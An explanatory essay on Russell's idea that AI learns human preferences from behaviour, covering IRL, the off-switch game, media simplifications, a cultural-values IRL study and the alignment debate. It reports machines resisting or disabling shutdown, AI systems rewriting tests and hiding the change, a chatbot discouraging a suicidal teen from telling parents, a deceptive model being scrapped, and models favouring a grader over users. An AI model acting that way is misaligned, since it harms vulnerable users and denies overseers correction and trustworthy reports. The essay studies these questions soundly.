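# The popular claim that AI can learn human values by watching people

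## What Stuart Russell proposed

The claim that AI can learn human values by watching people shortens a research proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading textbook on artificial intelligence. The proposal reached a general audience in April 2017 through his TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017). The talk ended by describing machines that pursue only human objectives, are uncertain what those objectives are, and "will watch all of us to learn more" about them. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) set the idea out at book length. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as the people it serves would want. Watching people is only one part of the proposal, and the argument that such machines would be safe depends mostly on their uncertainty about human objectives.

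### The trouble with fixed objectives

Engineers have mostly built AI systems by writing down an objective and leaving the machine to find the actions that best achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model, and he criticizes it because people are bad at writing down objectives. King Midas starved after he was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives a more ordinary example. If you reward a cleaning robot for picking up dirt, its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and pick it up again.

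While machines are weak, people can notice a mistake, switch the machine off and try again. Russell worries about machines capable enough to prevent that. If such a machine's only objective is to fetch coffee, anything that stops it counts as a failure, including a person switching it off. As he put it in the talk, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The machine would therefore resist being switched off even if nobody had programmed in a survival instinct.

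### Three principles

Russell's remedy is to stop putting the objective into the machine. He offers three principles instead, as guidance for researchers rather than laws for machines to obey.

Russell's first principle is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." Such a machine has no goals of its own and would protect itself only as far as people want it intact. In the talk, Russell spoke of human "values", and added that he meant nothing "touchy-feely, goody-goody", only how people would like their lives to go. In the book he switched to "preferences", because "values" made people think of morality and ask whose values he planned to install. If you could watch two films, each showing in full a future you might live through, your preference would be for the one you would rather live. Preferences in this sense cover everything from pizza toppings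 to the survival of the species. A machine that had learned someone's values in this sense would be good at predicting which life that person would pick, but that would not give it a conscience. Russell imagines a separate model for each person on Earth, rather than one ideal set of values for everybody.

The second principle is that "the machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." People are also uncertain about some of their own preferences. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell gave the example of durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. He had never tried it, so he didn't know whether he would like it, and no engineer could have programmed in the answer.

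The third principle brings in watching: "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." Russell's "behavior" includes much more than a camera would record. On the same podcast, he counted spoken requests, failure to answer a question (maybe the person is annoyed), and everything anyone has ever written down, filmed or broadcast. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) added commands, permissions, artifacts and social structures. In the book, even carpets count, since people lay them because they like walking on something soft. Much of the evidence is therefore language, some of which people produce specifically to tell the machine what they want.

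### Working back from behaviour

The third principle is based technically on a method that Russell began developing in the late 1990s. He and two biologists hoped to train a simulated insect to move like a real one by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does. They needed a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, but nobody knew a cockroach's reward function. Walking to the supermarket one day, Russell noticed how the slope and the broken paving changed his gait. He realised that they should solve the reverse problem, because they already had the behaviour and wanted the reward function behind it. Working out a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL.

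Suppose a machine watches a driver who can take a coastal road or a faster one inland. It considers two hypotheses, that she prefers the view and that she prefers speed, and starts by giving each a probability of 50%. It also assumes that drivers take the road they prefer 80% of the time. One morning she takes the coastal road. A driver who prefers the view is four times as likely to do that as one who prefers speed (80% against 20%), so the probability that she prefers the view rises to 80%. A second coastal trip multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%.

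This inference depends on the 80% figure, which is a model of the chooser, an assumption about how a person's preferences, errors and habits produce their choices. If the figure were 50%, the machine would learn nothing from a thousand trips. The inference depends just as much on the list of hypotheses. If the driver takes the coast road because her mother lives on it, the machine will still assign a higher and higher probability to her liking scenery. Russell's own example in the book has the same structure. A robot infers that a passenger doesn't much care about aisle seats because she never checks the seat map. That inference also works only because the robot starts with some assumption about what a person who cared would have done.

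Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what people do without inferring what they want. A car trained this way on this driver takes the coast road because she took it. If the road is closed, the imitator has no example to follow, whereas a car that has inferred that she likes views can look for another scenic route. Russell's favourite real example is his Berkeley colleague Pieter Abbeel's work on helicopter aerobatics. Copying an expert pilot's control movements worked badly because the wind and other conditions are never quite the same twice. Inferring the path the pilot was trying to fly worked well enough to beat the pilot, whose hands are slower and who constantly corrects small mistakes.

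Russell used the same distinction to answer the objection he expected from the TED audience, that people behave badly and nobody wants a robot that behaves like them. He said that a machine that sees a passport official take bribes to pay for his children's schooling won't start taking bribes. It will learn that the man wants his children in school and help with that. This is a fair defence of IRL, but not of imitation learning, which does copy what people do.

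A third method, learning from comparisons, involves asking people directly for their preferences. The driver, for example, repeatedly chooses the better of two planned routes. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides the training loop into three parts that run in parallel: the system produces behaviour, people judge pairs of short segments from it, and a program fits a reward function to their judgements, which the system then tries to maximise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback grew out of this method. Like IRL, it produces an estimated reward function, but the evidence comes from people's judgements of examples that somebody chose to show them, so it provides little information about anything the examples left out.

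### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in IRL as a way to build helpful machines. The first is that if a robot watches a person drink coffee every morning and adopts that person's reward function, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximizing the person's reward, so that it tries to get coffee for the person.

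The other, deeper fault is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as though no robot were there. People who know that a learner is watching act differently. In the book's example, a surgeon with a trainee at the table explains each step, points out mistakes to avoid and describes what she would do if things went wrong. She would have no reason to do any of this if she were working alone.

So the paper has the robot act alongside the human instead of only watching. In an assistance game, which the paper calls cooperative IRL, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, set by the human's reward function. Only the human knows that function. The robot starts by assigning probabilities to the possible reward functions and updates them as the two interact. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's lead author, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the two players share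 a goal and that the big difference between them is what information they have.

Russell's paperclip game illustrates the difference between watching a person and playing a game with her. Harriet can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie the robot sees what she makes and then produces 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 45¢ to her and a staple 55¢. On her own she would make two staples, worth $1.10. If she does that in the game, Robbie makes 90 more, for a total of $50.60. If she gives up ten cents by making one of each, worth $1.00, Robbie takes this as a signal to make 50 of each, and the total comes to $51.00. An IRL program that assumed she was working alone would wrongly conclude that she values the two items exactly equally, because only then would one of each be an efficient choice.

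### Why uncertainty carries the safety argument

None of this yet explains why a machine would let anyone switch it off. For that Russell uses another small game, and the figures in it are the book's own. Robbie is now a software assistant that could book Harriet an expensive hotel. On Robbie's information the booking is worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. There are three options:

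- Book at once, which is worth 10 on average.
- Drop the plan (switch itself off, in effect), which is worth 0.
- Propose the booking and let Harriet decide. There is a 40% chance that she would hate it and will stop it, for 0, and a 60% chance that she would like it, in which case it is worth 30 on average. That makes 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Deferring wins by 8 because it avoids a 40% chance of a bad booking, which would do an average damage of 20. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved the general result in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). If the person always decides correctly, deferring never scores worse than acting or quitting, and it scores strictly better whenever the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

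If the machine is instead certain that the booking is worth +10, it gains nothing by asking Harriet, and it loses by asking if there is any chance that she will wrongly refuse. This is true however it became certain, even if it watched her for ten years. Uncertainty alone isn't quite enough to make asking worthwhile, since the machine must also treat her decision as evidence about what the plan is worth to her. If it treats her use of the switch as unrelated to whether the plan is good, waiting is never better than the best of the other two options.

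Watching people can also weaken a machine's reason to defer to them. The off-switch game ends after one move, and the machine learns only from whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if the machine had other sources of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs some other way and then decide. Rohin Shah, who worked on these questions at Russell's Berkeley centre, described such a plan in a newsletter review of the book: disable the button, do something harmless, observe the human for a while, and act later. He didn't think this was obviously bad, as long as the machine doesn't grow confident in the wrong reward. But it is a problem for anyone who thinks that watching people is what makes the machine safe.

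The hotel sum also assumes that Harriet never makes a mistake. Russell notes in the book that Robbie should defer less to someone who does, without putting a number on it, and his figures make one easy to find. Suppose she decides wrongly with probability p, whatever the stakes. Her right decisions are worth 18 on average. If she got everything backwards she would block every good booking and approve every bad one, for −8. Deferring is then worth 18(1 − p) − 8p, or 18 − 26p, and it beats booking at once only while p is below about 0.31. (If she errs mainly when little is at stake, as people often do, the machine can tolerate more errors than that.)

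That margin shrinks fast as the assistant grows more confident. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, moves the range to between −10 and 90, so that the assistant is 90% sure the guest will like the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40, and deferring to a faultless guest is worth 40.5. By the same error calculation, deferring is no longer better once she is wrong about 1.2% of the time. Neth points out that a noisy line that sometimes turns "yes" into "no" would have the same effect, even if the guest herself made no errors.

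The same calculation explains an answer Russell gave after his TED talk. Chris Anderson, the host, asked whether a machine could simply be hardwired to comply whenever any human tries to switch it off. "Absolutely not," Russell said. He gave the example of a five-year-old riding to preschool in a self-driving car, where nobody would want the child to be able to shut the car down on the way. He said the machine has to judge how sensible a person is and defer more to people who are more sensible.

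This answer is coherent but slightly unnerving, because the machine estimating p is the same machine whose mistakes the switch is there to catch. According to Shah's review, Ryan Carey argued in a paper that a shutdown button is a last resort, so it shouldn't depend on the machine's beliefs being right. A similar problem arises when the machine has information the human lacks. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, shows that such a machine will sometimes avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational.

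Anderson had also asked whether a very intelligent machine might come to prefer knowledge to ignorance and rewrite its own goals. Russell replied that it would "only become more certain as it becomes more correct." He is more careful in the book. Suppose Robbie starts out certain that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25¢ and 75¢, when the true value is 12¢. More evidence will make Robbie increasingly sure of 25¢, and it will again be a machine with a fixed and wrong objective. Russell advises never ruling out a possible preference in advance, but he also said that he knew of no working robot that could handle an open-ended list of preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine with too much uncertainty is safe to correct but not very useful, so adding more uncertainty doesn't solve the problem.

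In the talk, Russell said that one can prove a theorem that people are better off with a machine of this kind. In the book, he compares the rational human in such theorems to the perfectly rigid beam in an engineering textbook, and adds that people are probably much further from rational than beams are from rigid. The talk also included brief warnings. Russell saw some reasons for optimism, chiefly the mass of written evidence and the commercial cost of getting it wrong, but he said "the real difficulties, in fact, are us." He meant that people act against their own preferences, and that there are a great many people, who want different things. "I don't expect that this is going to get solved very quickly," he said. He left these difficulties out of his summary a few minutes later, which described machines that watch all of us.

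## How talks, reviews and news stories simplified it

Russell had been explaining the idea to general readers for about two years before the TED talk, and his early explanations left less out. In a 2015 essay for Edge, a website where scientists write for the public, he suggested inverse reinforcement learning as one way for machines to learn "the broad system of human values." In his example, a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, but doesn't come to want coffee itself. Russell also expected machines to have "an extended conversation with us" and explore our literature and history before doing anything serious. He didn't think this would be easy in practice, because people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed."

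Some of the later confusion began with Russell's own wording. He ended the essay by saying that this work turns moral philosophy into "a key industry sector", and Time ran a similar piece by him as *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry*. Russell (2017) still described the machine's objective as maximizing the realization of "human values" in conference slides three months before the TED talk. By the time he changed the word in the book, people had taken "values" in the ordinary moral sense. In April 2016 a critic had argued in Slate's *Why You Can't Teach Human Values to Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the real question was "which humans ought to decide those values." That is a fair question about a moral code that engineers install in every machine, but it doesn't fit Russell's plan well, because he wants machines to model each person separately. A machine that serves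 several people still has to weigh them against each other, however.

More retellings came in August and September 2016, when Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Solon (2016), in *The rise of robots*, told Guardian readers that the centre would work on "people-pleasing AIs". Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, wrote that researchers would train systems "to understand what a human really wants". In *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, Carmichael and Bart Selman, one of the centre's investigators, discussed autonomous weapons and household robots for the elderly, but not learning from behaviour. Hays (2016), in *Scientists attempt to teach robots human values*, described researchers working to "instill their software with human values", which is close to the opposite of Russell's proposal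 that engineers stop putting objectives into machines.

Cornell University's article *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences* (2016) mentions behaviour in one sentence, which says that Russell "has suggested robots should learn about human decision-making by observing human activity." It follows a passage about a runaway trolley, in which the Cornell computer scientist Joseph Halpern points out that nobody knows how many people the crash would kill and that more data would give better estimates. The article therefore discusses uncertainty only about what will happen, and treats it as something to remove with more data. In Russell's proposal, the uncertainty that matters is about what people want, and it keeps the machine willing to accept correction.

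On its page for Russell's talk, TED promises "robots with uncertainty", but also robots that solve problems using "common sense, altruism and other human values." In the talk, Russell used "altruism" to name his first principle, that the machine has no interests of its own. TED's page instead lists altruism as one of the human values a robot might learn.

### What reviewers took from the book

*Human Compatible* set out the whole argument in October 2019, and reviewers picked up very different parts of it. Ian Sample, in the Guardian, left out learning from behaviour but kept the idea that machines should be uncertain about what we want. He wrote that such machines "will never object to being shut down." Russell had denied this on stage in 2017, using his example of the five-year-old in the self-driving car. The theorem behind the claim applies only to people who always decide correctly.

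David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed Russell's book for Nature and criticized its definition of intelligence. In passages quoted by the review site Book Marks, he calls Russell's account "dizzyingly inconsistent" and objects that it reduces intelligence to "instrumental rationality", meaning skill at achieving whatever goals one has. Leslie uses this to argue that superintelligent machines may never exist. Even if he is right, that doesn't affect how a machine might learn what people want.

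Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, credits Russell with pioneering IRL but doesn't describe it. She also mistakes his definition of beneficial machines, whose "actions can be expected to achieve our objectives," for a puzzling definition of intelligence. Russell calls a machine intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve *its* objectives. His book proposes replacing "its" with "our", so confusing the two definitions misses the book's point.

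Two longer accounts from January 2020 are much better. The blogger Scott Alexander (2020), in *Book Review*, kept the uncertainty and described evidence that has little to do with watching. His machine treats "your master's commands as evidence" about a goal it can only estimate. Its owner tells it to make paperclips, then shouts and lunges for the switch when it starts converting the dog into paperclips. The machine treats the lunge as evidence that the owner doesn't want this.

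Alexander said he was skipping the mathematics, but he passed on the book's warning about preferences that a robot has ruled out in advance. He also passed on the opposite danger, in which a robot that considers every possibility learns only what a paperclip was worth to Harriet at 12:08 a.m. on January 14th, when she was standing in her bedroom. Russell answered that current thinking about machine learning covers the general idea. Alexander found this answer "half-meaningless and half-reassuring."

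Natalie Wolchover's feature for Quanta Magazine is the fullest popular retelling. She printed all three principles, worked through the hotel game and explained why irrational behaviour and changing preferences make the problem hard. She also showed that much of the research goes beyond watching people. In Scott Niekum's lab at the University of Texas, robots received demonstrations ranked from worse to better, inferred what improved along the ranking, and could then do better than the demonstrators.

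Even so, Wolchover made two slips. She wrote that a machine's "only goal should be to learn more about what our preferences are", whereas Russell's machine is supposed to satisfy them. A machine with only that goal would have no reason to fetch the coffee. She also reported the off-switch theorem without its assumption that Harriet decides correctly, though she kept the condition that the machine must be uncertain.

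A few months later, the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed Russell on his podcast, in the episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. "To really oversimplify it," Carroll said, we would stop telling AIs what we want, and they might "watch our actual behavior and from that work backwards". His summary left out the machine's uncertainty about what people want.

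### Five changes

Five changes account for most of the difference between Russell's proposal and the popular claim. One is leaving out the AI's uncertainty about human values, which is easy to do because the sentence still makes sense without it. In 2021, Wikipedia's article *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* said that in the centre's main method "the AI infers human values from observing human behavior." The next sentence mentions the off-switch work as a separate line of research, so a reader couldn't tell that both are part of the same argument.

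Popular accounts also narrow human behaviour to what an onlooker could see. The web page for Carroll's episode describes machines learning our goals "by actually observing how humans behave", which leaves out requests, answers to questions and most of what people have ever written. This omission makes the idea look weaker than it is. An onlooker can't tell whether a driver takes the coast road for the view or to see her mother, but a machine that can ask the driver has a better chance of finding out.

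Popular explanations can blur the difference between inferring people's goals and copying their behavior. In December 2025 the University of Washington explained IRL with a robot that would watch tennis professionals and "learn to emulate them by inferring goals such as scoring points." But a robot that had inferred the goal wouldn't need to emulate the professionals, and it might score more with a serve that no human arm could manage.

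Even readers who are aware of the difference between preferences and morals can move from one to the other. A retired hobby writer working through Russell's book posted a question online titled *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*. The writer understood why Russell had chosen the word "preferences", but still wrote, "at the risk of confusing things, let me use the word values".

The last simplification was to present a research programme as a technique that already works. ScienceBlog's *AI Learns Cultural Values by Watching Humans Play Video Games* said University of Washington researchers "think they've found an answer" to the problem of building AI that respects cultural differences.

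A less obvious case is a column by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022). Mitchell doubts that IRL can teach a machine anything as subtle as kindness, but she credits it with another method's success. She writes that researchers have used IRL to teach robots to do backflips, and explains in brackets that people viewed short clips of the robot's attempts and "chose the one that looked best". The robot learned from these comparisons, without anyone having to demonstrate a backflip. If this counts as IRL, every success of human feedback would wrongly count as evidence that machines can learn values by watching people.

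### The onion soup study

The University of Washington study did use IRL on people's behaviour, so it's a better test of the popular claim than the backflip. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults living in the US, 110 who described themselves as Latino and 190 as White. They paid each participant $2 for about ten minutes, mostly spent on a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two chefs work side by side for 60 seconds, and each earns ten points for every onion soup delivered. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them.

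Participants played the first round in the left kitchen. They didn't know that the chef in the right kitchen was a bot. It called for help whenever it passed by empty-handed. Participants could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this left them less time to make their own soups. Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14.

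The difference between the averages is real but a poor guide to any one person. Oliveira, Li and colleagues reported in the study's 2023 preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, that gender, age, race and politics together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. The gap between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. In the second round participants swapped sides, and half met a bot that gave them onions. Those people shared significantly more in the third round, so a minute of good treatment was enough to change the behaviour the researchers were treating as a cultural value.

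Gender further complicates the comparison. Men shared more than women, and the gender effect in the paper's appendix is twice the group effect. Men made up 48% of the Latino group but only 22% of the White group. Oliveira and colleagues adjusted for gender and report that Latino participants still shared significantly more. But the AI agents learned from each group's unadjusted play. If the two effects simply add, the extra 26 percentage points of men in the Latino group contribute about half as much as the group effect, so gender would account for about a third of the gap in sharing between the groups.

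To train the agents, the researchers cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. In 476 of these, the onion went to the other chef. The program received each moment as 18 numbers rather than as video. The researchers had chosen these numbers to cover things like the chef's position and whether there was an onion on the bridge. The program started with an estimated reward function, trained a simulated chef to maximize it, compared where that chef went with where the people had gone, and adjusted the estimate to bring the two closer. The researchers did this separately for each group, and also for the generous sequences alone and the selfish ones alone.

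The researchers compared the resulting agents by a "sharing ratio", the average reward an agent assigns to the steps of giving an onion away divided by the average for cooking with it. The agent trained on Latino participants had a higher ratio than the one trained on White participants, and both fell between the all-generous and all-selfish agents. Without further training, the order of the two groups held in six new kitchen layouts with different distances to the bridge and stove. This is modest evidence for IRL, because the agents were applying a learned reward in kitchens where nobody had demonstrated the task.

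The donation task is much weaker evidence. An agent with a regular salary decides at each step whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The kitchen data contains nothing about money, so the researchers linked the two tasks by hand. They relabelled "other agent has onion" as "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" as "I have the resource", and reused the learned rewards. Both agents got a reward of 1 for having money themselves. For the other agent having money, the Latino-trained agent got 0.27 and the White-trained agent got 0.08. The researchers added a penalty for running out of money, then trained each agent on the new task for 100,000 episodes.

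The Latino-trained agent donated more often, which is unsurprising because the two agents differed only in how much reward each got for the other agent having money. ScienceBlog wrote that "No new training was provided" for this task, which is false of the donations, though true of the kitchen layouts. The University Network's *AI Learns Cultural Values by Watching People Play Video Games* went further and reported that the system had "internalized a broader preference for helping others". The system had carried over one number from the kitchen, which differed between the groups, and the researchers had given that number a new label.

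The researchers had toned down their claims by the time they published. The preprint had "moral machines" in its title, and its abstract described the results as, as far as the researchers knew, "the first demonstration" of their kind. The published title has "AI" instead, and the abstract describes "a proof-of-concept demonstration". Some of the publicity, however, misdescribed the data. In a September 2025 article for a university magazine, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Joseph (2025) wrote that the data came from people "making explicit value judgments". The researchers had avoided such data because they wanted the agents to learn from what people did.

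The University of Washington announced in December that AI "could learn cultural values by observing human behavior". ScienceBlog and The University Network dropped the "could" from their headlines, but both gave the main limits near the end: the study covered two groups and one kind of behaviour in a simple game. PYMNTS ran a similar headline, *New Research Shows AI Agents Learn Altruism From Human Behavior*, but explained in the article that such models capture "what participants did rather than what they should have done."

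Even an accurate headline would have described something different from Russell's proposal. Each agent in the study adopts its group's reward function and acts on it, as if the robot in Russell's 2015 essay had learned to want coffee itself. The agent works from a single estimate, without any doubt that would lead it to ask someone, and no person in the game can stop it.

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their study settles little. They built the features for this game, and they paid everyone a flat fee, so participants who helped lost points but no money. They also cite research in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently once the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, so generosity in one setting may not predict generosity in another. They suggest having Latino and White people play the donation game themselves, and write that "the AI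 is culturally misaligned" if those people don't behave as the agents did.

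## The view that learned values make alignment manageable

In the TED talk, Russell gave two reasons for optimism. One was the amount of written evidence. He said machines are going to read everything people have ever written, and most of it is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it." The accounts of people getting upset are the useful part, because they show what people object to and often why.

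The other reason was commercial. Russell imagined a household robot that has to feed hungry children when their parent is late home. The fridge is empty, so the robot cooks the family cat, because it hasn't learned that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. The headline "Deranged robot cooks kitty for family dinner" would destroy the domestic robot industry, so companies have a strong incentive to get human values right long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine.

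This incentive may have some force. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. But customers punish the failures they notice, and a deceptive model is hard to notice without the kind of testing OpenAI did.

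Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on alignment, drew hope from the robot that learned to do backflips from people's choices between video clips. In Melanie Mitchell's column for Quanta Magazine, he says it's "not such a stretch" to replace "backflip" with something vaguer, like "helpfulness" or "kindness". This is a decent argument, since most people can recognise kindness even if they can't define it. But while a clip shows the whole of a backflip, whether an act was kind often depends on why someone did it and what happened to the other person afterwards, and a judge comparing two clips may not see either.

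### The language-model version

The optimistic case became much stronger once language models could discuss kindness. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, should change people's minds about how hard alignment is. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had warned for years about machines that do what you said instead of what you meant. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, you wish for your mother to be far from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when Mickey wants it to fill a cauldron.

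GPT-4 generally did what Barnett meant. It could also tell good outcomes from bad ones "with fidelity approaching an average human." Barnett thought this went a long way towards solving the value identification problem, which is to find a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is. You could describe an outcome to the model, ask how good it is, and use the answer as the function's output. This takes more than understanding human values, because a system that understood them might still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett was not arguing that GPT-4 "actually cares about maximizing human value."

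Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, published on a new website called AI Optimists. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering, but not the dominant source of risk", as quoted in Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. In *The conscience of AI*, a profile by Oregon State University, Pope says that he and others who don't think AI dooms us want to "advance" their view "in the public conversation".

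This claim differs from Russell's, although both involve machines learning values from people. Developers first train a language model to imitate text, then adjust it using people's comparisons and other rewards, such as credit for solving a problem. They don't have it assign a probability to each reward function its user might have. A chatbot may say it isn't sure what you want, but it has learned to give that reply and may not give it when the stakes are high. Russell's machine lets Harriet decide because it calculates that her decision will give it information about its objective. The off-switch theorem applies to machines that make this calculation, so it gives no reason to expect a chatbot to accept being switched off.

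The language-model argument therefore has to work without Russell's safety argument. It needs three steps:

1. Information about what people value exists.
2. An AI system can model it.
3. The system will act on it.

### What the written record leaves out

There is a great deal of information about everyday life. For example, an assistant that books hotels can learn from millions of complaints about hotels. But Russell warned his TED audience that books are biased towards "kings and princes and elite white male people doing stuff", and said a machine would have to allow for this.

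A harder problem is that people have never faced some of the choices a powerful machine might make for them. In *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), a later talk, Russell said that in some areas human behaviour provides no evidence and people don't know their own preferences either. For example, nobody has written from experience about living for three hundred years. A theorem also shows that preferences can't be inferred from behaviour without assumptions about how people choose, and writing is a kind of behaviour. So the record is good enough for many uses, but it provides little evidence about situations that only a very capable machine could bring about.

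### Modelling what people want

In a December 2022 column for Quanta Magazine, Mitchell doubted that machines could model ethical concepts at all. Her example was truthfulness. We want AI systems to be truthful, but also to hold back sometimes to protect someone's privacy or avoid insulting them. She thought machines would first need humanlike concepts, and called this AI's most important open problem.

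Her doubt looks less justified now. Within a year Barnett was offering to bet that AI systems in the near future would distinguish valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as reliably as people do. The pessimists didn't take the other side. Soares agreed that AI systems would work out what people want, and added that "this was never under dispute". He wrote this in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a response to an essay by Belrose and Pope that he had only skimmed.

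Barnett has a fair case that some of it was in dispute. He quotes Soares writing in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". But Barnett says the current arguments matter far more.

A model can give good verdicts and still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose it misjudges one plan in a thousand. Someone who asks it about ten plans has roughly a 1% chance of encountering a mistake. A machine that searches a million plans for the highest score will encounter about a thousand mistakes, and if the model rates even one terrible plan above all the good ones, the machine will choose it. Barnett thinks it's unreasonable to demand better than human-level judgement. He is probably right about a system that gives advice, but ordinary human judgement has never been subjected to a search like that.

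### Knowing and caring

Most of the disagreement is about whether a system that can model human values will act on them. In *Quick takes*, Soares answered "nope; not by default; that's the hard bit". He and Yudkowsky argued this at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement that calls superintelligent AI "very likely to pursue the wrong goals."

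Their main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to pass on their genes, and gave them a taste for sugar, salt and fat because those foods helped them do so. Their descendants invented ice cream and birth control. People now understand what natural selection favoured, but they still use contraception because understanding it doesn't make them want it. Soares expects AI training to work similarly, producing drives that accompany good behaviour during training but no longer do so later, when the system has more options.

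Soares gave some present-day examples in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. According to Mounk, users had reported AI systems that rewrote the tests for a programming task instead of solving it. When the users objected, a system would admit its mistake, then do it again and hide the change. Soares also discussed a chatbot that had discouraged a suicidal teenager from telling their parents. He said that if you describe such a case to a chatbot, it will tell you that a chatbot shouldn't talk that way, and that these systems "sort of know the difference between right and wrong."

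Mounk suggested a more ordinary explanation. Developers train chatbots both to please users and to follow rules, and these aims can conflict, much as a welfare officer may want to help a claimant but have to apply the regulations. This seems plausible, but it doesn't support the optimistic argument, because a system that pleases users when it should protect them is still failing to act on a value it can state.

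Pope replied in the comments under Soares's post that Soares had missed the point. He and Belrose meant that values are "easy features to learn / internalize / hook up to decision making", so a system would be aligned with human values, and not merely know them, before it was capable enough to destroy civilisation. He also rejected the comparison between evolution and gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks, because the two work so differently. Gradient descent calculates how each of a network's internal numbers affects its score and adjusts them all to improve it. In a passage that Byrnes quotes from their essay, Belrose and Pope argue that if an AI were secretly plotting murder, gradient descent would dismantle the circuits behind the plot and reuse them for something that improved performance.

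Byrnes answered that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, so learning systems don't always overwrite such desires. He found many of the essay's arguments, and many pessimistic ones, plausible for AI trained like today's language models. He mainly objected that people were building other kinds of AI and would take the essay as reassurance about those.

The best recent reply to the evolution analogy is *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025). Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, pointed out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't make fitness their motive. Language models pick up human concepts, including goodness, from the text they learn to imitate, so later training can use those concepts. He added that it hasn't been very hard to make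 "pretty reasonable human assistants". Many people became more worried in 2023 when Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved strangely, and Carlsmith thinks they should become less worried when later chatbots don't.

Carlsmith is right that the concept of goodness is available to a model. But a model that has read about AI training, or been through a lot of it, also has the concept of a grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Further training could lead the model to aim at high scores instead of at being good. Wherever the grader rewards good behaviour, models with either aim will behave the same way and get the same scores.

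### An experiment on what models follow

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes the grader wants and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

They started with harmless matters of coding style. In Python you can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. The researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and the other copy's said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and subtracted the second copy's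 rate of comprehensions from the first's. If the result is positive, the model sides with the grader. (For most comparisons they used log-odds instead of raw percentages, so that a habit already near 0% or 100% could still register a change.)

The researchers found that they had to set two parties against each other. In early trials they gave a model beliefs about only one party, and it drew conclusions about the others. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers also avoided simply stating the grader's wishes in the prompt because models sometimes recognise this as a test and choose whatever they think will look good.

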